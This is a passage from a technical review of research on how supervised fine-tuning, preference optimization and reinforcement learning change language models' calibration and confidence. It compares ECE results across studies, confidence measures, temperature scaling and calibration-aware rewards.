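The explanation fails on TriviaQA without documents, where accuracy stayed near 54 per cent but ECE fell from 0.255 to 0.191 after GRPO and 0.172 after DPO. Average confidence fell from about 72 per cent to 50 after GRPO and 53 after DPO, so neither model was overconfident on average, but their probabilities were too extreme in both directions. One tenth of the GRPO model's answers had an average confidence of 1 per cent but were right 44 per cent of the time.

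The way GRPO works helps explain why it left so many extreme probabilities in place. For each question, it samples a group of answers, eight in this experiment, and scores each one 1 or 0. An answer's advantage is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. If six of the eight answers are right, each right answer has an advantage of 0.58 and each wrong one has an advantage of −1.73.

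If the model gives a wrong letter a probability of 0.999, all eight GRPO samples will almost always be that letter. They then all score 0, so every advantage is zero and the reward provides no correction. SFT corrects these mistakes most strongly, because the right letter has a probability of 0.001 or less, which makes the cross-entropy at least 6.9.

DPO had a different problem. In each pair, the preferred response was a right answer and the rejected one was a random wrong label or, for GSM8K and TriviaQA, an empty string. With β = 0.05, the DPO loss gives the right answer a 95 per cent probability of being preferred only once training has widened the log-probability gap between the two responses by 59. When the answer is a single letter, a gap that large leaves the rejected letter with practically no probability.

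The experiment is good evidence that, on trained tasks, SFT can recalibrate a model that has already been through reinforcement learning. We can infer little from it about general instruction tuning, because it tested no unseen task and the starting model was already overconfident. The model was also trained on calibration unusually directly. For GSM8K and TriviaQA, confidence was the probability of "Yes" when the model judged its own answer, and the training set included right and wrong answers for it to judge, which ordinary demonstrations do not.

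For GSM8K and TriviaQA, Xie and colleagues sampled answers from the starting model and used the correct ones as demonstrations. When they used GSM8K's original solutions instead, accuracy fell from 92.5 to 83.1 per cent. General instruction tuning usually relies on answers from people or other models, so it may disrupt a model more.

### Repairing an overconfident model with more SFT

Xiao and colleagues tested whether the benefit of SFT carries over to a benchmark outside the training data. They trained the four models they had chosen for poor calibration on 3,000 questions from MMLU, MedMCQA and OpenBookQA. They used a form of LoRA for five epochs, with cross-entropy loss on the answer alone. They then tested the models on 2,000 other questions from the same three sources and on ARC-Challenge, which was not in the training data.

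| Model | ECE, trained exams | ECE, ARC-Challenge | Accuracy, ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 Tulu 3 8B | 0.195 → 0.024 | 0.121 → 0.069 | 78.1% → 80.0% |
| Vicuna 7B v1.5 | 0.142 → 0.038 | 0.085 → 0.033 | 52.3% → 61.7% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.156 → 0.054 | 0.133 → 0.023 | 66.4% → 70.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.201 → 0.065 | 0.132 → 0.042 | 75.7% → 78.6% |

Calibration improved on ARC-Challenge in all four models. Vicuna's improvement could come entirely from higher accuracy, because its accuracy rose by more than its ECE fell. In the other three models, accuracy rose by at most about two fifths of the fall in ECE, so their confidence must have become more realistic too.

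Vicuna is also the most informative case for the dispute over the loss, because SFT was its only fine-tuning before the calibration repair. Both rounds of fine-tuning used cross-entropy, so the loss can't explain why the first left the model poorly calibrated on exams and the second largely fixed it. The second round's data matched the test much more closely.

ARC-Challenge is a fairly easy test of transfer. Like the training exams, it asks for one letter out of four, and its school science questions resemble those in OpenBookQA. The repair may have calibrated the models' letter probabilities on such exams, which wouldn't necessarily improve their calibration when they have to name a film director. The result shows that SFT's benefit can extend to new questions in a familiar format, but not whether it extends to new formats.

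The repair also did little harm to the models' chat behaviour. Tulu gave the preferred response the higher probability in 73.0 per cent of UltraFeedback pairs before the repair and in 74.6 per cent after it. Exam confidence can therefore fall a lot without reversing a model's preferences between responses. This is evidence against a tight link between the two, although the measure shows only which response is more likely, not by how much.

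### When training on the task is not enough

Training with cross-entropy doesn't always calibrate a model, even on the tasks it was trained on. In a second version of the repair, Xiao and colleagues used the same sources but also trained the models to predict the text of the questions. Accuracy on the exams used in training rose to between 83 and 91 per cent, but ECE ended between 0.088 and 0.122, much higher than after training on the answers alone.

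They explain this with a threshold, which is the highest accuracy a model can reach with an ECE of zero. By definition, a model above the threshold must lose accuracy to become perfectly calibrated, while a model below it in principle need not. The theory doesn't predict where the threshold lies for a real model, so it describes the result more than it explains it.

The accuracy gain is also suspiciously large. Tulu went from 62 to 90 per cent after training on only 3,000 questions. With a calibration penalty added to the same loss, Tulu still reached 83 per cent on the trained exams but scored only 80 per cent on ARC-Challenge, no better than after the simpler repair. Tulu would show this pattern if some test questions also appeared in the training set and it had memorized them. Such overlap would also affect the first repair's results on the trained exams, which would make ARC-Challenge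 the safer test.

Another puzzle is that label smoothing barely helped here. It left Tulu's ECE on the trained exams at 0.190, but it prevented most of the damage when researchers applied it while instruction-tuning base models. Smoothing may be better at preventing miscalibration than at repairing it, but the two sets of experiments differ in too many ways to establish that.

Long training can also undo the benefit on a trained task. *Confident in a Confidence Score* followed models for up to ten epochs and found that token probabilities tended to rise with further training, whether or not the outputs improved. For Llama 3.1 8B on SQuAD, a test of questions about a passage, 51 per cent of the final outputs had higher confidence but lower quality than the outputs after one epoch, while 12 per cent showed the reverse. Xie and colleagues trained on 51,200 examples during SFT, or about one and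 a half epochs of a 35,000-example set, so they stopped well before such overtraining.

*Confident in a Confidence Score* also found slightly higher confidence on outputs that resembled the training data, on datasets including SQuAD and GSM8K. This effect alone would make a model less confident on unseen tasks, so it can't explain overconfidence there. But it is another sign that confidence after SFT partly reflects familiarity rather than correctness.

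### Held-out tests in a familiar format

The closest 2026 test of the question comes from Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*. They trained three Qwen3 models with SFT or GRPO on 500 questions from CommonsenseQA and tested them on OpenBookQA. Separately, they trained the models on 500 prompts from an OpenAI content-moderation dataset and tested them on XSTest, whose prompts check whether a model mistakes harmless requests for dangerous ones. The models had to label each prompt safe or unsafe. The table gives the ECE on the two held-out tests:

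| Model and test | Before | After SFT | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B, OpenBookQA | 0.190 | 0.046 | 0.115 |
| Qwen3 4B, OpenBookQA | 0.107 | 0.048 | 0.067 |
| Qwen3 8B, OpenBookQA | 0.072 | 0.043 | 0.049 |
| Qwen3 1.7B, XSTest | 0.230 | 0.119 | 0.202 |
| Qwen3 4B, XSTest | 0.182 | 0.083 | 0.122 |
| Qwen3 8B, XSTest | 0.155 | 0.068 | 0.135 |

SFT improved calibration in every case, and did so more than GRPO. Yaldiz and colleagues conclude that the benefits of SFT extend beyond the training distribution. That is true of these tests, but each has the same answer format and general subject as the training data, much as ARC-Challenge did in the repair experiment.

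Calibration transferred only partly to XSTest. After SFT, the 1.7B model's ECE was 0.035 on the moderation data but 0.119 on XSTest, where its accuracy was about 8 percentage points lower. ECE rose by about as much as accuracy fell, as one would expect if the model were equally confident on both datasets. The 4B and 8B models had about the same accuracy on both, and their ECE rose by only about 0.03.

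OpenBookQA can't show whether a model becomes overconfident by carrying its confidence over unchanged from CommonsenseQA, because all three models scored about 10 percentage points higher on OpenBookQA. Unchanged confidence would, if anything, make a model look less overconfident there. A harder multiple-choice test would have been a more demanding check.

The comparison between SFT and GRPO also mixes the effect of the loss with the effect of reasoning, because the GRPO models wrote out their reasoning before answering, while SFT trained the models to answer at once. Yaldiz and colleagues found that a model's reasoning has mostly settled the answer before the model produces its final token. In samples taken before training, at least 94 per cent of the final answers had a probability above 0.99. When the researchers replaced the reasoning with reasoning from another question that led to a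 different answer, between 92 and 100 per cent of decisions changed, and the models were almost as certain of the new answers. A GRPO model's confidence could therefore stay extreme mainly because it reasons first.

They then modified GRPO to give the final answer its own cross-entropy loss. The target is the chosen answer when it is right and equal probability on every option when it is wrong. Compared with ordinary GRPO, this lowered the ECE on XSTest from 0.202 to 0.155 for the 1.7B model, from 0.122 to 0.089 for the 4B model and from 0.135 to 0.064 for the 8B model. This comparison is better evidence about the objective than the one with SFT, because both versions reason before they answer.

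All three Qwen3 models were very overconfident before this training, so the study, like the experiments by Xie and colleagues and Xiao and colleagues, shows how SFT affects a model that is already poorly calibrated. It can't show whether SFT would preserve the calibration of a base model. The best evidence on that question still comes from models tuned on general instructions and tested on exams, where SFT usually made calibration worse.

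### Changing the reward instead of the method

If reinforcement learning were itself the cause of overconfidence, changing the reward shouldn't help much. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, tested this with a method called reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The model gives an answer and states a confidence q between 0 and 1, and its reward is

R = a − (q − a)²,

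where a is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term is the Brier score, a standard measure of forecasts. Ordinary RLVR gives a lucky guess and a well-founded answer the same reward. RLCR gives a wrong answer a reward of −1 if the model states a confidence of 1, but 0 if it states a confidence of 0.

For an answer with a probability p of being right, the expected reward is

E[R] = p² − (q − p)².

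The second term is zero when q = p, so the model does best by stating its true chance of being right. The remaining p² is largest for the answer most likely to be right, so the calibration term gives no incentive to answer badly. With a logarithmic score, the model could earn more by answering badly. An answer with a 50% chance of being right and a stated confidence of 0.5 would earn about 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, while an answer certain to be wrong, with a stated confidence of 0, would earn 0.

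Damani and colleagues trained the Qwen2.5-7B base model with GRPO on 20,000 examples from a modified HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one passage. They removed some of the relevant passages so that the model would often have too little information. They then tested on six datasets not used in training, including TriviaQA, GSM8K and the graduate-level science questions in GPQA.

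| Model | Accuracy, HotpotQA | ECE, HotpotQA | Accuracy, unseen tests | ECE, unseen tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Ordinary RLVR | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

Results on trained tasks can be misleading for reinforcement learning too. RLVR appeared to improve calibration on HotpotQA but made it worse on the unseen tests. If nearly all the error was overconfidence, average stated confidence rose from about 93 per cent to nearly 100 on both, and calibration error fell on HotpotQA only because accuracy rose even more. Accuracy barely changed on the unseen tests, so the error grew. The study by Xie and colleagues found lower ECEs after GRPO and DPO, but ECE could similarly have risen on unseen tasks.

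RLCR was better calibrated than RLVR on both kinds of test, although both used the same algorithm and training questions. The RLCR prompt also asked the model to analyse its uncertainty, so Damani and colleagues tested the reward and the prompt separately. Adding the analysis to the RLVR model lowered its ECE on unseen tests only from 0.46 to 0.39. The RLCR model had an ECE of 0.26 even without the analysis, so the reward accounts for most of the improvement.

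This is strong evidence that the choice of reward matters more than the use of reinforcement learning, but it applies directly only to confidence that a model states in words. The average probability of the RLVR model's answer tokens had an ECE of 0.42 on unseen tests. The paper gives no such figure for RLCR, so its token-level confidence may not have improved as much as its stated confidence.

Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, repeated the comparison with two models from Cohere, which they trained on mathematics problems. The table gives the ECE of stated confidence on three unseen tests:

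| Model and test | Before | Ordinary RLVR | RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, GPQA | 0.419 | 0.609 | 0.149 |
| 7B, TriviaQA | 0.276 | 0.317 | 0.161 |
| 7B, SimpleQA | 0.720 | 0.789 | 0.546 |
| 30B, GPQA | 0.248 | 0.400 | 0.130 |
| 30B, TriviaQA | 0.298 | 0.418 | 0.144 |
| 30B, SimpleQA | 0.887 | 0.942 | 0.437 |

On every test, rewarding correctness alone raised calibration error, and RLCR lowered it. These tests are much further from the training data than ARC-Challenge was from the exams in the repair experiment, so a calibration objective can have some effect on tasks quite different from those in the training data. However, the 30B model's accuracy on GPQA was 43 per cent after RLCR, compared with 60 per cent after ordinary RLVR.

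This transfer failed on SimpleQA, where RLCR left both models badly overconfident even though their ECEs on mathematics were only 0.092 and 0.029. They answered only about 5 per cent of the SimpleQA questions correctly, compared with about 80 per cent of the mathematics problems. The Brier score, like cross-entropy, is a proper scoring rule, but training with it can't ensure that a model lowers its confidence enough on a harder, unfamiliar task.

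Calibration on the training task also poorly predicts which training method will transfer best. CALIBER trains a model to state its confidence twice. Before reasoning, the model estimates how often it would solve the problem, and after answering, it estimates whether that answer is right. When Finlay and colleagues swapped the training targets for the two estimates, the 7B model's ECE barely changed on mathematics, from 0.028 to 0.024, but rose on SimpleQA from 0.296 to 0.529.

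SFT can help with this kind of training if its data includes the model's mistakes. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes an SFT stage before RLCR in which models learn reasoning and answers only from correct responses, but learn to state confidence from both correct and incorrect ones. This improved calibration on average across eight benchmarks similar to the training data and eight unlike it. Training confidence only on correct responses gave weaker calibration. Ordinary instruction tuning has a similar weakness because its demonstrations are all answers worth imitating, so none shows the model where it is likely to be wrong.

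## Does the answer depend on how confidence is read?

Chat models usually look more overconfident than the base models they come from, whether researchers compare the probabilities of answer letters, average the token probabilities of a short answer or count how often repeated samples agree. But the size of the gap and the effect of the prompt both vary a great deal between these measures. Preference optimization tends to raise the confidence that models state in words, but doesn't consistently make it worse calibrated.

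### What one temperature can repair

Temperature scaling is the standard quick repair for an overconfident model. It divides all the logits by the same number, the temperature T, before turning them into probabilities:

p(j) = exp(zⱼ / T) / Σₖ exp(zₖ / T).

Suppose a model gives the letters A to D logits of 4, 2, 1 and 0. A has a probability of 0.83 at temperature T = 1, which leaves the logits unchanged, and 0.58 at T = 2. A is still the most likely answer, so accuracy stays the same. Researchers choose the T that gives the lowest calibration error on questions with known answers.

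Xiao and colleagues used temperature scaling as a baseline for their repair by further fine-tuning. These are the ECE values before and after scaling:

| Model | Fine-tuning it had received | Mixed exam questions | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 Tulu 3 8B | SFT, DPO and probably RLVR | 0.195 → 0.113 | 0.121 → 0.068 |
| Mistral 7B | SFT and DPO | 0.201 → 0.080 | 0.132 → 0.099 |
| OLMo 2 7B | SFT and DPO | 0.156 → 0.067 | 0.133 → 0.116 |
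| Vicuna 7B v1.5 | SFT only | 0.142 → 0.060 | 0.085 → 0.022 |

On the exam questions, applying a single temperature removed 42 per cent of Tulu's error and between 57 and 60 per cent of the error in Vicuna, Mistral and OLMo 2. Vicuna had no preference optimization, so the overconfidence that a temperature can fix isn't limited to models trained with DPO.

A low ECE after temperature scaling doesn't show that training mostly sharpened the model's confidence and left its information about its own answers intact. A temperature can also cut the ECE to zero for a model that gives every answer the same confidence, which has no such information. A high remaining ECE doesn't show that information was lost either, because one temperature would leave a good deal of error if training had sharpened confidence more on some kinds of question than on others.

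AUROC would help to settle this, but Xiao and colleagues don't report it. Huang and colleagues provide some indirect evidence from chat models' answers with a confidence of at least 0.95. Dropping the least confident fifth of these answers raised accuracy from 74.6 to 77.7 per cent for Mistral 7B and from 73.8 to 79.3 per cent for Qwen3 8B. Dropping answers at random would have left accuracy unchanged, while a perfect ranking would have raised it above 92 per cent for both models. Even among the most confident answers, then, confidence still carries some information about correctness, though not much.

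The same paper gives a starker comparison based on semantic entropy, which measures how much the meanings of repeated samples vary. Its AUROC was 0.78 for base models and 0.51 for chat models. The chat figure probably overstates the drop, because it appears to come only from answers above the 0.95 threshold, where meanings vary little.

If a company sends doubtful answers to a human reviewer, temperature scaling makes its confidence threshold better reflect the actual chance that an answer is correct. Scaling does little to improve the selection of answers for review, because it leaves their ranking by confidence almost unchanged. A reviewer who can check only a fifth of the answers will receive nearly the same fifth with or without it.

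A temperature chosen on one kind of question can also be wrong for another. Suppose a model chooses between two answers and always gives its choice a probability of 0.98. The best temperature is 9.6 if the model is right 60 per cent of the time and 2.8 if it is right 80 per cent of the time. Using 9.6 on the easier questions would lower its confidence to 0.60, making it underconfident by 0.20.

On ARC-Challenge, which was not used in the calibration, temperature scaling removed 74 per cent of Vicuna's calibration error but only 12 per cent of OLMo 2's. The easier questions can't explain this difference, since Vicuna's accuracy rose more than OLMo 2's compared with the exams (9 percentage points against 4). When Xiao and colleagues checked the calibration of each answer letter separately, OLMo 2 also had the highest error of the four models (0.133, about twice Tulu's), and scaling reduced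 it only to 0.120. One possible cause is a bias towards particular letters, which temperature scaling can weaken but not remove.

### Answer letters and free answers

Two papers seem to disagree about how well calibrated Llama 3.1 8B is, but they may have tested different versions of it. Huang and colleagues measured an ECE of 0.262 for the chat version on factual questions and 0.018 for the base model. Xiao and colleagues left Meta's official model out of their study partly because it did fairly well in their tests, but they give no figure and write that the model's place in the training sequence is unclear. If they tested the base model, the results don't conflict.

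Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' figures for answer letters on MMLU allow a firmer comparison. With letters, calibration error rose from 0.066 in the base model to 0.118 in the chat model, an increase of about 0.05. With free answers, post-training added about 0.24, nearly five times as much.

The 0.262 is uncertain. A breakdown by dataset in the same paper gives the chat model an ECE of 0.388 on PopQA and 0.338 on TriviaQA. The number of right answers with a confidence of at least 0.95 also differs, from 4,996 in the main results to 10,330 in the breakdown. I wouldn't rely heavily on the exact size of the error, but all three values are more than twice the 0.118 measured with letters.

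Some of this gap would appear even if the model were equally confident in both formats. Suppose it answers half of the questions correctly with full confidence and guesses the rest with a confidence of 0.6. With four options, a quarter of its guesses will be right, so it is overconfident by 0.35 on the guessed questions and has an ECE of 0.175 overall. If it has to produce a name instead, nearly all its guesses will be wrong, and the ECE will be about 0.30.

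Averaging over the tokens of a name can widen the gap further. The choice of questions also matters. Huang and colleagues found that confident errors on PopQA were most common for subjects whose Wikipedia pages had between 10 and 10,000 views a month, and exam questions are seldom about subjects that obscure.

The ranking of two models may be more stable than the size of their errors. Xiao and colleagues considered Tulu worse calibrated than Meta's official version of Llama 3.1 8B. On the factual questions, about 13 per cent of the confident answers from Tulu's final model were wrong, compared with 11 per cent for Meta's chat model. So the two papers agree on the ranking if the official model in the exam tests was the chat version.

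Even for free-form answers, averaging token probabilities and drawing samples can give different impressions of a model's confidence. Huang and colleagues took 1,000 high-confidence errors by Mistral 7B and Qwen3 8B and sampled ten new answers to each question. At a temperature of 0.7, which sharpens the distribution, the original error persisted in 68 per cent of cases for Mistral and 72 per cent for Qwen. At a temperature of 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, it persisted in 44 and 50 per cent.

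Those last figures are surprisingly low. A four-token answer with a geometric mean token probability of 0.95 has a joint probability of at least 0.81, so the model should give it in about four samples out of five. Many of the answers may have been long, or the paper's test of persistence may require more than one match. Either way, a measure based on samples, like the one Nakkiran and colleagues used, might assign much lower confidence to many of these "near-certain" errors.

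### With and without the chat template

To see how much of the gap comes from the chat template, Huang and colleagues also gave three chat models the bare question. The table shows the number of high-confidence errors on all 22,267 questions, and how much of the increase over the base model remained without the template:

| Model | Base | Chat, with template | Chat, without template | Increase that remained |
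|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 63 | 1,630 | 864 | 51% |
| Llama 3 8B | 18 | 637 | 108 | 15% |
| Qwen3 8B | 92 | 924 | 378 | 34% |

Without the template, the chat models still made between 4.1 and 13.7 times as many high-confidence errors as their base models. The paper's main results give different base counts for Mistral (97) and Qwen (50), but with those counts the multiples are still 8.9 and 7.6. Training must therefore have changed the weights in a way that produces confident errors even without the template.

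Huang and colleagues attribute most of the overconfidence to the weights. Their counts don't support this for Llama 3 or Qwen3, where most of the increase disappeared when the template was removed. The division between weights and template is somewhat artificial in any case, because a template can only have this effect if later training taught the model how to respond to it.

The prompts differed in another way. The paper describes the bare prompt as identical to the base model's, but according to its appendix, the base model also got two solved examples and an instruction to give only the name. Without these, a chat model may answer in a full sentence, which lowers the geometric mean and could hide some confident errors. Giving the chat models the same examples would have been a cleaner test.

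Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that the template matters much less with answer letters. One likely reason is that a letter is a single token under either prompt, while the length and wording of a free answer can change. Both teams tested finished chat models, so neither result separates the effect of SFT from that of the later stages.

### Confidence stated in words

*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* asked models to answer a question and then rate their confidence from 0 to 10. On CommonsenseQA, the SFT versions of Llama 3 8B and Tulu 2 7B used a fairly wide range of ratings, but the versions trained further with PPO and DPO, respectively, gave mostly high ones. The paper concludes that RLHF makes models more overconfident when they rate their own confidence.

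Its larger comparison supports this only in part. The researchers measured the ECE of the ratings on six datasets, once with direct answers and once with step-by-step reasoning. For Llama 3 8B, the ECE fell after PPO in nine of the twelve cases, although the paper's summary describes PPO as degrading calibration. For Mistral 7B with direct answers, the ECE rose after PPO on five of the six datasets, but never by more than 0.017. When the same Mistral SFT model was trained with DPO instead, the ECE rose in six cases and fell in six.

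Ratings rose while calibration error fell because accuracy rose too. On GSM8K with step-by-step reasoning, the Llama SFT model solved 54.8 per cent of the problems and had an ECE of 0.437. If nearly all of that error was overconfidence, the model's average rating was already above 98 per cent, which left preference optimization little room to worsen overconfidence by raising ratings. PPO brought the average close to 100 per cent, but accuracy rose to 73.9 per cent, so the ECE fell to 0.257.

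*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* attributes the high ratings to a bias in reward models. It tests this with RewardBench, a collection of response pairs in which one response is better. The researchers made two copies of each response and added a confidence rating of 7 to 10 to one copy and 0 to 3 to the other. For the better responses, the reward model ArmoRM preferred the copy with the high rating in 2,884 cases and the copy with the low rating in 89, which is reasonable because high confidence suits a good answer. But it also preferred the high rating for the worse responses, by 2,598 cases to 374.

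The bias was much weaker in the Tulu 2 DPO model, which can serve as a reward model because DPO defines a reward from the model's own probabilities. On the worse responses, its reward favored the high rating by 1,755 to 1,222. If the bias explains overconfident ratings, it should have a stronger effect in PPO with a reward model like ArmoRM than in DPO.

A controlled comparison shows that a biased reward model can affect the confidence ratings of the model it trains. Researchers ran PPO on Llama 3 8B twice, including some prompts that asked for a confidence rating. One run used the ordinary reward model, and the other used a version trained to prefer high ratings on good responses and low ratings on bad ones. On CommonsenseQA with direct answers, the expected calibration error was 0.222 with the ordinary reward model and 0.121 with the corrected one, while accuracy was about 77 per cent in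 both runs.

Standard PPO, without prompts that asked for confidence ratings, ended with an ECE of 0.173, lower than the SFT model's 0.208. This makes sense, because the reward model had few explicit ratings to favour. In ordinary preference training, the bias would have to work mostly through an assertive tone, and this experiment didn't test that effect.

The researchers also tried leaving the reward model alone and changing the reward instead:

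r = r̂ + 2(r̂ − r̄)(s − 0.5).

Here r̂ is the reward for the response without its rating, r̄ is a running average of these rewards, and s is the rating on a scale from 0 to 1. A rating of 9 out of 10 adds 0.8 to the reward of a response that scores one point above the average, and subtracts 0.8 from the reward of one that scores one point below. This adjustment lowered the ECE on CommonsenseQA to 0.046.

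The method treats an answer as correct if its reward is above average, so it needs no answer key. It therefore repeats the reward model's mistakes about which answers are good. RLCR, the calibration reward that Damani and colleagues tested, avoids this problem but needs questions with checkable answers.

None of this is evidence about token-level confidence, because a rating is text that the model generates after its answer. Suppose a model gives the letter B a probability of 0.6 and then writes "Confidence: 9", giving the 9 a probability of 0.95. Training that rewards high ratings can raise the 0.95 without changing the 0.6. A reward model scores only the finished text, not the probabilities behind it, so its bias toward high ratings doesn't explain why an answer letter would become too probable. That must have another cause, such as the way the RLHF and DPO objectives amplify preferences.

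### Before, during and after reasoning

With models that reason before they answer, researchers must also choose where in the text to read confidence. Yaldiz and colleagues found that the reasoning has usually made the final answer almost certain by the time the model writes it. *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared token-level signals before, during and after the reasoning.

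Three copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct were trained on the same mathematics problems. The first was trained by SFT on a stronger model's reasoning, using only reasoning that reached the right answer. The second was trained with GRPO, which rewarded correct answers. The third was trained by on-policy distillation, in which the model writes its own reasoning and the stronger model supplies target probabilities for each token.

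Their confidence score at each position uses the k most likely next tokens:

c = −(1/k) · Σ ln p(v).

The score is high when one token has most of the probability, because the other tokens' probabilities are then very small, so their negative logarithms are large. With k = 2, probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 give a score of 0.69, while 0.98 and 0.02 give 1.97.

Before the model began reasoning, Li and colleagues tested whether this score predicted which problems it would solve. During the model's reasoning, they stopped attempts whose recent confidence fell below a threshold and excluded them from the results. After the reasoning was complete, they took a majority vote among the most confident tenth of the attempts and compared it with a vote among all the attempts.

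| Model | Before: AUROC, average of four tests | During: accuracy on AIME 2025, full budget → 30% of tokens | After: accuracy, all attempts → most confident tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.594 | not reported | 46.2% → 46.4% |
| SFT | 0.526 | 15.1% → 23.7% | 59.8% → 54.4% |
| GRPO | 0.320 | 18.8% → 21.7% | 57.4% → 62.8% |
| On-policy distillation | 0.644 | 18.5% → 23.5% | 58.5% → 53.5% |

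Distillation gave the most useful signal before the reasoning, SFT during it, and GRPO after it. SFT's lead is the least consistent of the three. On MATH500, the largest of the four tests, early stopping gained 6.6 percentage points after distillation but 4.6 after SFT.

Before reasoning, the GRPO model's confidence had an AUROC of 0.320, well below the 0.5 expected from guessing, so the model tended to be more confident at the start of problems it went on to fail. Its confidence was still informative, since reversing the ranking would give an AUROC of 0.680, slightly better than distillation. A user would need some problems with known answers to discover that the ranking was reversed.

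Similarly, after distillation, wrong attempts became more confident than right ones late in the reasoning. Averaging confidence over a whole attempt therefore mixes a helpful signal with a misleading one. When Li and colleagues used confidence from only the first 60 per cent of each attempt, accuracy after distillation rose from 53.5 to 55.0 per cent, still below the plain majority vote. For GRPO, they used only the last 40 per cent, and accuracy rose from 62.8 to 63.3 per cent. They chose these ranges on AIME 2024, one of the four tests, so the gains may be slightly overstated.

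The comparison between SFT and reinforcement learning can reverse depending on where confidence is read. Xie and colleagues read it from class labels and yes-or-no self-judgements, and found that it separated right from wrong answers better after SFT than after GRPO. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, confidence averaged over the full reasoning helped to select answers after GRPO but made selection worse after SFT.

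All of these results are about ranking. The score c is not a probability and has no upper limit, so ECE can't be computed from it. A model could rank its attempts well and still be badly overconfident in its answers. The tests are all in mathematics, and each year's AIME has only 30 problems. The starting model had already been instruction-tuned, so the experiment can't show which stage first made it overconfident.

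## How far open checkpoints can separate the stages

Comparing successive checkpoints can't establish whether SFT or preference optimization harms calibration more, because the order of the stages, the data and the amount of training change along with the method. In a 2023 experiment that ran RLHF from two starting points, it improved calibration from one and worsened it from the other.

### What the order of training hides

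Suppose a base model's average confidence exceeds its accuracy by 0.02, and either SFT or DPO alone would raise this gap to 0.12. Both push the same answers towards certainty, so together they would raise it only to 0.14. A developer who runs SFT first would see an increase of 0.10 after SFT and 0.02 after DPO, and may conclude that DPO is nearly harmless. If DPO came first, the increase would be 0.10 after DPO and 0.02 after SFT.

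SFT could also make DPO more harmful, for instance by teaching the model a blunt style of answer that DPO then strengthens. When SFT always comes first, researchers can't distinguish this effect from a DPO stage that would be harmful from any starting point.

A few open models were not trained in the usual order. *Represented but misread* (2026) lists checkpoints for Apertus 1.5 8B, whose developers ran reinforcement learning before DPO. It also lists three training lines that start from the OLMo 3 7B base model. Two include SFT, while the third, RL-Zero, applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model. RL-Zero could help show what RLVR does without SFT, but no model on the list went through DPO without SFT.

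In Damani and colleagues' experiment, RLVR worsened calibration on unseen tests without any SFT before it, but they measured mainly stated confidence.

### RLHF with and without SFT first

In *SuperHF*, Mukobi, Chatain and colleagues (2023) ran PPO-style RLHF on LLaMA-7B and on a version they had first tuned on 12,379 instruction demonstrations. They also trained both models with their own method, SuperHF, which samples 16 responses to a prompt, picks the one a reward model scores highest, and trains on it with cross-entropy and a penalty for moving away from the starting model.

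They measured calibration on MMLU. They sorted the probabilities of all four answer letters into ten bins, including the letters the model didn't choose, and took the mean squared error between the resulting calibration curve and the diagonal:

| Starting model | Before | After RLHF | After SuperHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 0.0212 | 0.0162 | 0.0158 |
| LLaMA-7B after SFT | 0.0081 | 0.0102 | 0.0050 |

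The square roots give the typical gap in a bin between probability and accuracy, which was about 15 percentage points for LLaMA, 13 after RLHF alone, 9 after SFT alone and 10 after both.

In these results, SFT improved calibration, and so did RLHF when there was no SFT before it, so neither stage always makes calibration worse. Zhu and colleagues had also found that LLaMA-7B's calibration on MMLU improved after a little SFT. In both studies the base model had room to improve. In Mukobi and colleagues' tests, the base model answered only about 31 per cent of MMLU questions correctly, when guessing would give 25 per cent. Results from such a weak model may not apply to newer base models, which are usually well calibrated on this test.

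The improvement in calibration after RLHF alone is also weak evidence that RLHF doesn't harm calibration, since it may have seemed harmless without SFT only because the training had so little effect. RLHF did not significantly raise the reward when it started from LLaMA. It raised the reward much more when it started from the instruction-tuned model, and in that case calibration got worse.

Even the run that improved calibration shows a small sign of sharpening. Before training, LLaMA never gave an answer letter a probability above 0.9, the top bin, but after RLHF it sometimes did. The description suggests that the calibration error counts every bin equally. If so, a bin with very few answers affects the error as much as a bin with thousands, and small differences in the table could depend on these sparse bins.

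Starting from the instruction-tuned model, SuperHF raised the reward more than RLHF did, yet it improved calibration, which is harder to explain by the amount of training alone. Both methods used the same kind of reward model and prompts, so this result suggests that optimizing for preferences need not cause overconfidence. Mukobi and colleagues speculate that the cross-entropy loss was responsible for the improvement in calibration.

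The penalties may matter as well, because they measure distance in opposite directions. RLHF uses KL(π ‖ π_ref), while SuperHF uses KL(π_ref ‖ π). Suppose the starting model gives two answers probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and training raises the first:

| New probability of the first answer | RLHF penalty | SuperHF penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.98 | 0.42 | 0.90 |
| 0.999 | 0.50 | 2.09 |

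In this example, the RLHF penalty can't exceed 0.51, however certain the model becomes, while SuperHF's penalty grows without limit as the second answer's probability approaches zero. SuperHF's penalty works somewhat like label smoothing, except that the target for each answer is the starting model's own probability. The experiment didn't test the penalty's direction separately, and SuperHF's learning rate was also six times higher, so the cause remains uncertain.

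### Why the amount of training is hard to match

A comparison between stages also depends on the amount of training in each, which can vary widely within one pipeline. In the OLMo 3 7B runs in *WildTrace* (2026), SFT ran for two epochs at a learning rate of 8 × 10⁻⁵, DPO for one epoch at 1 × 10⁻⁶, and GRPO for 450 steps at the same rate as DPO. The learning rate was 80 times higher in SFT than in the later stages. If SFT increased overconfidence more than DPO in such a pipeline, its larger updates could be the reason. The opposite result would be stronger evidence that DPO causes overconfidence, because the effect would have appeared despite smaller updates.

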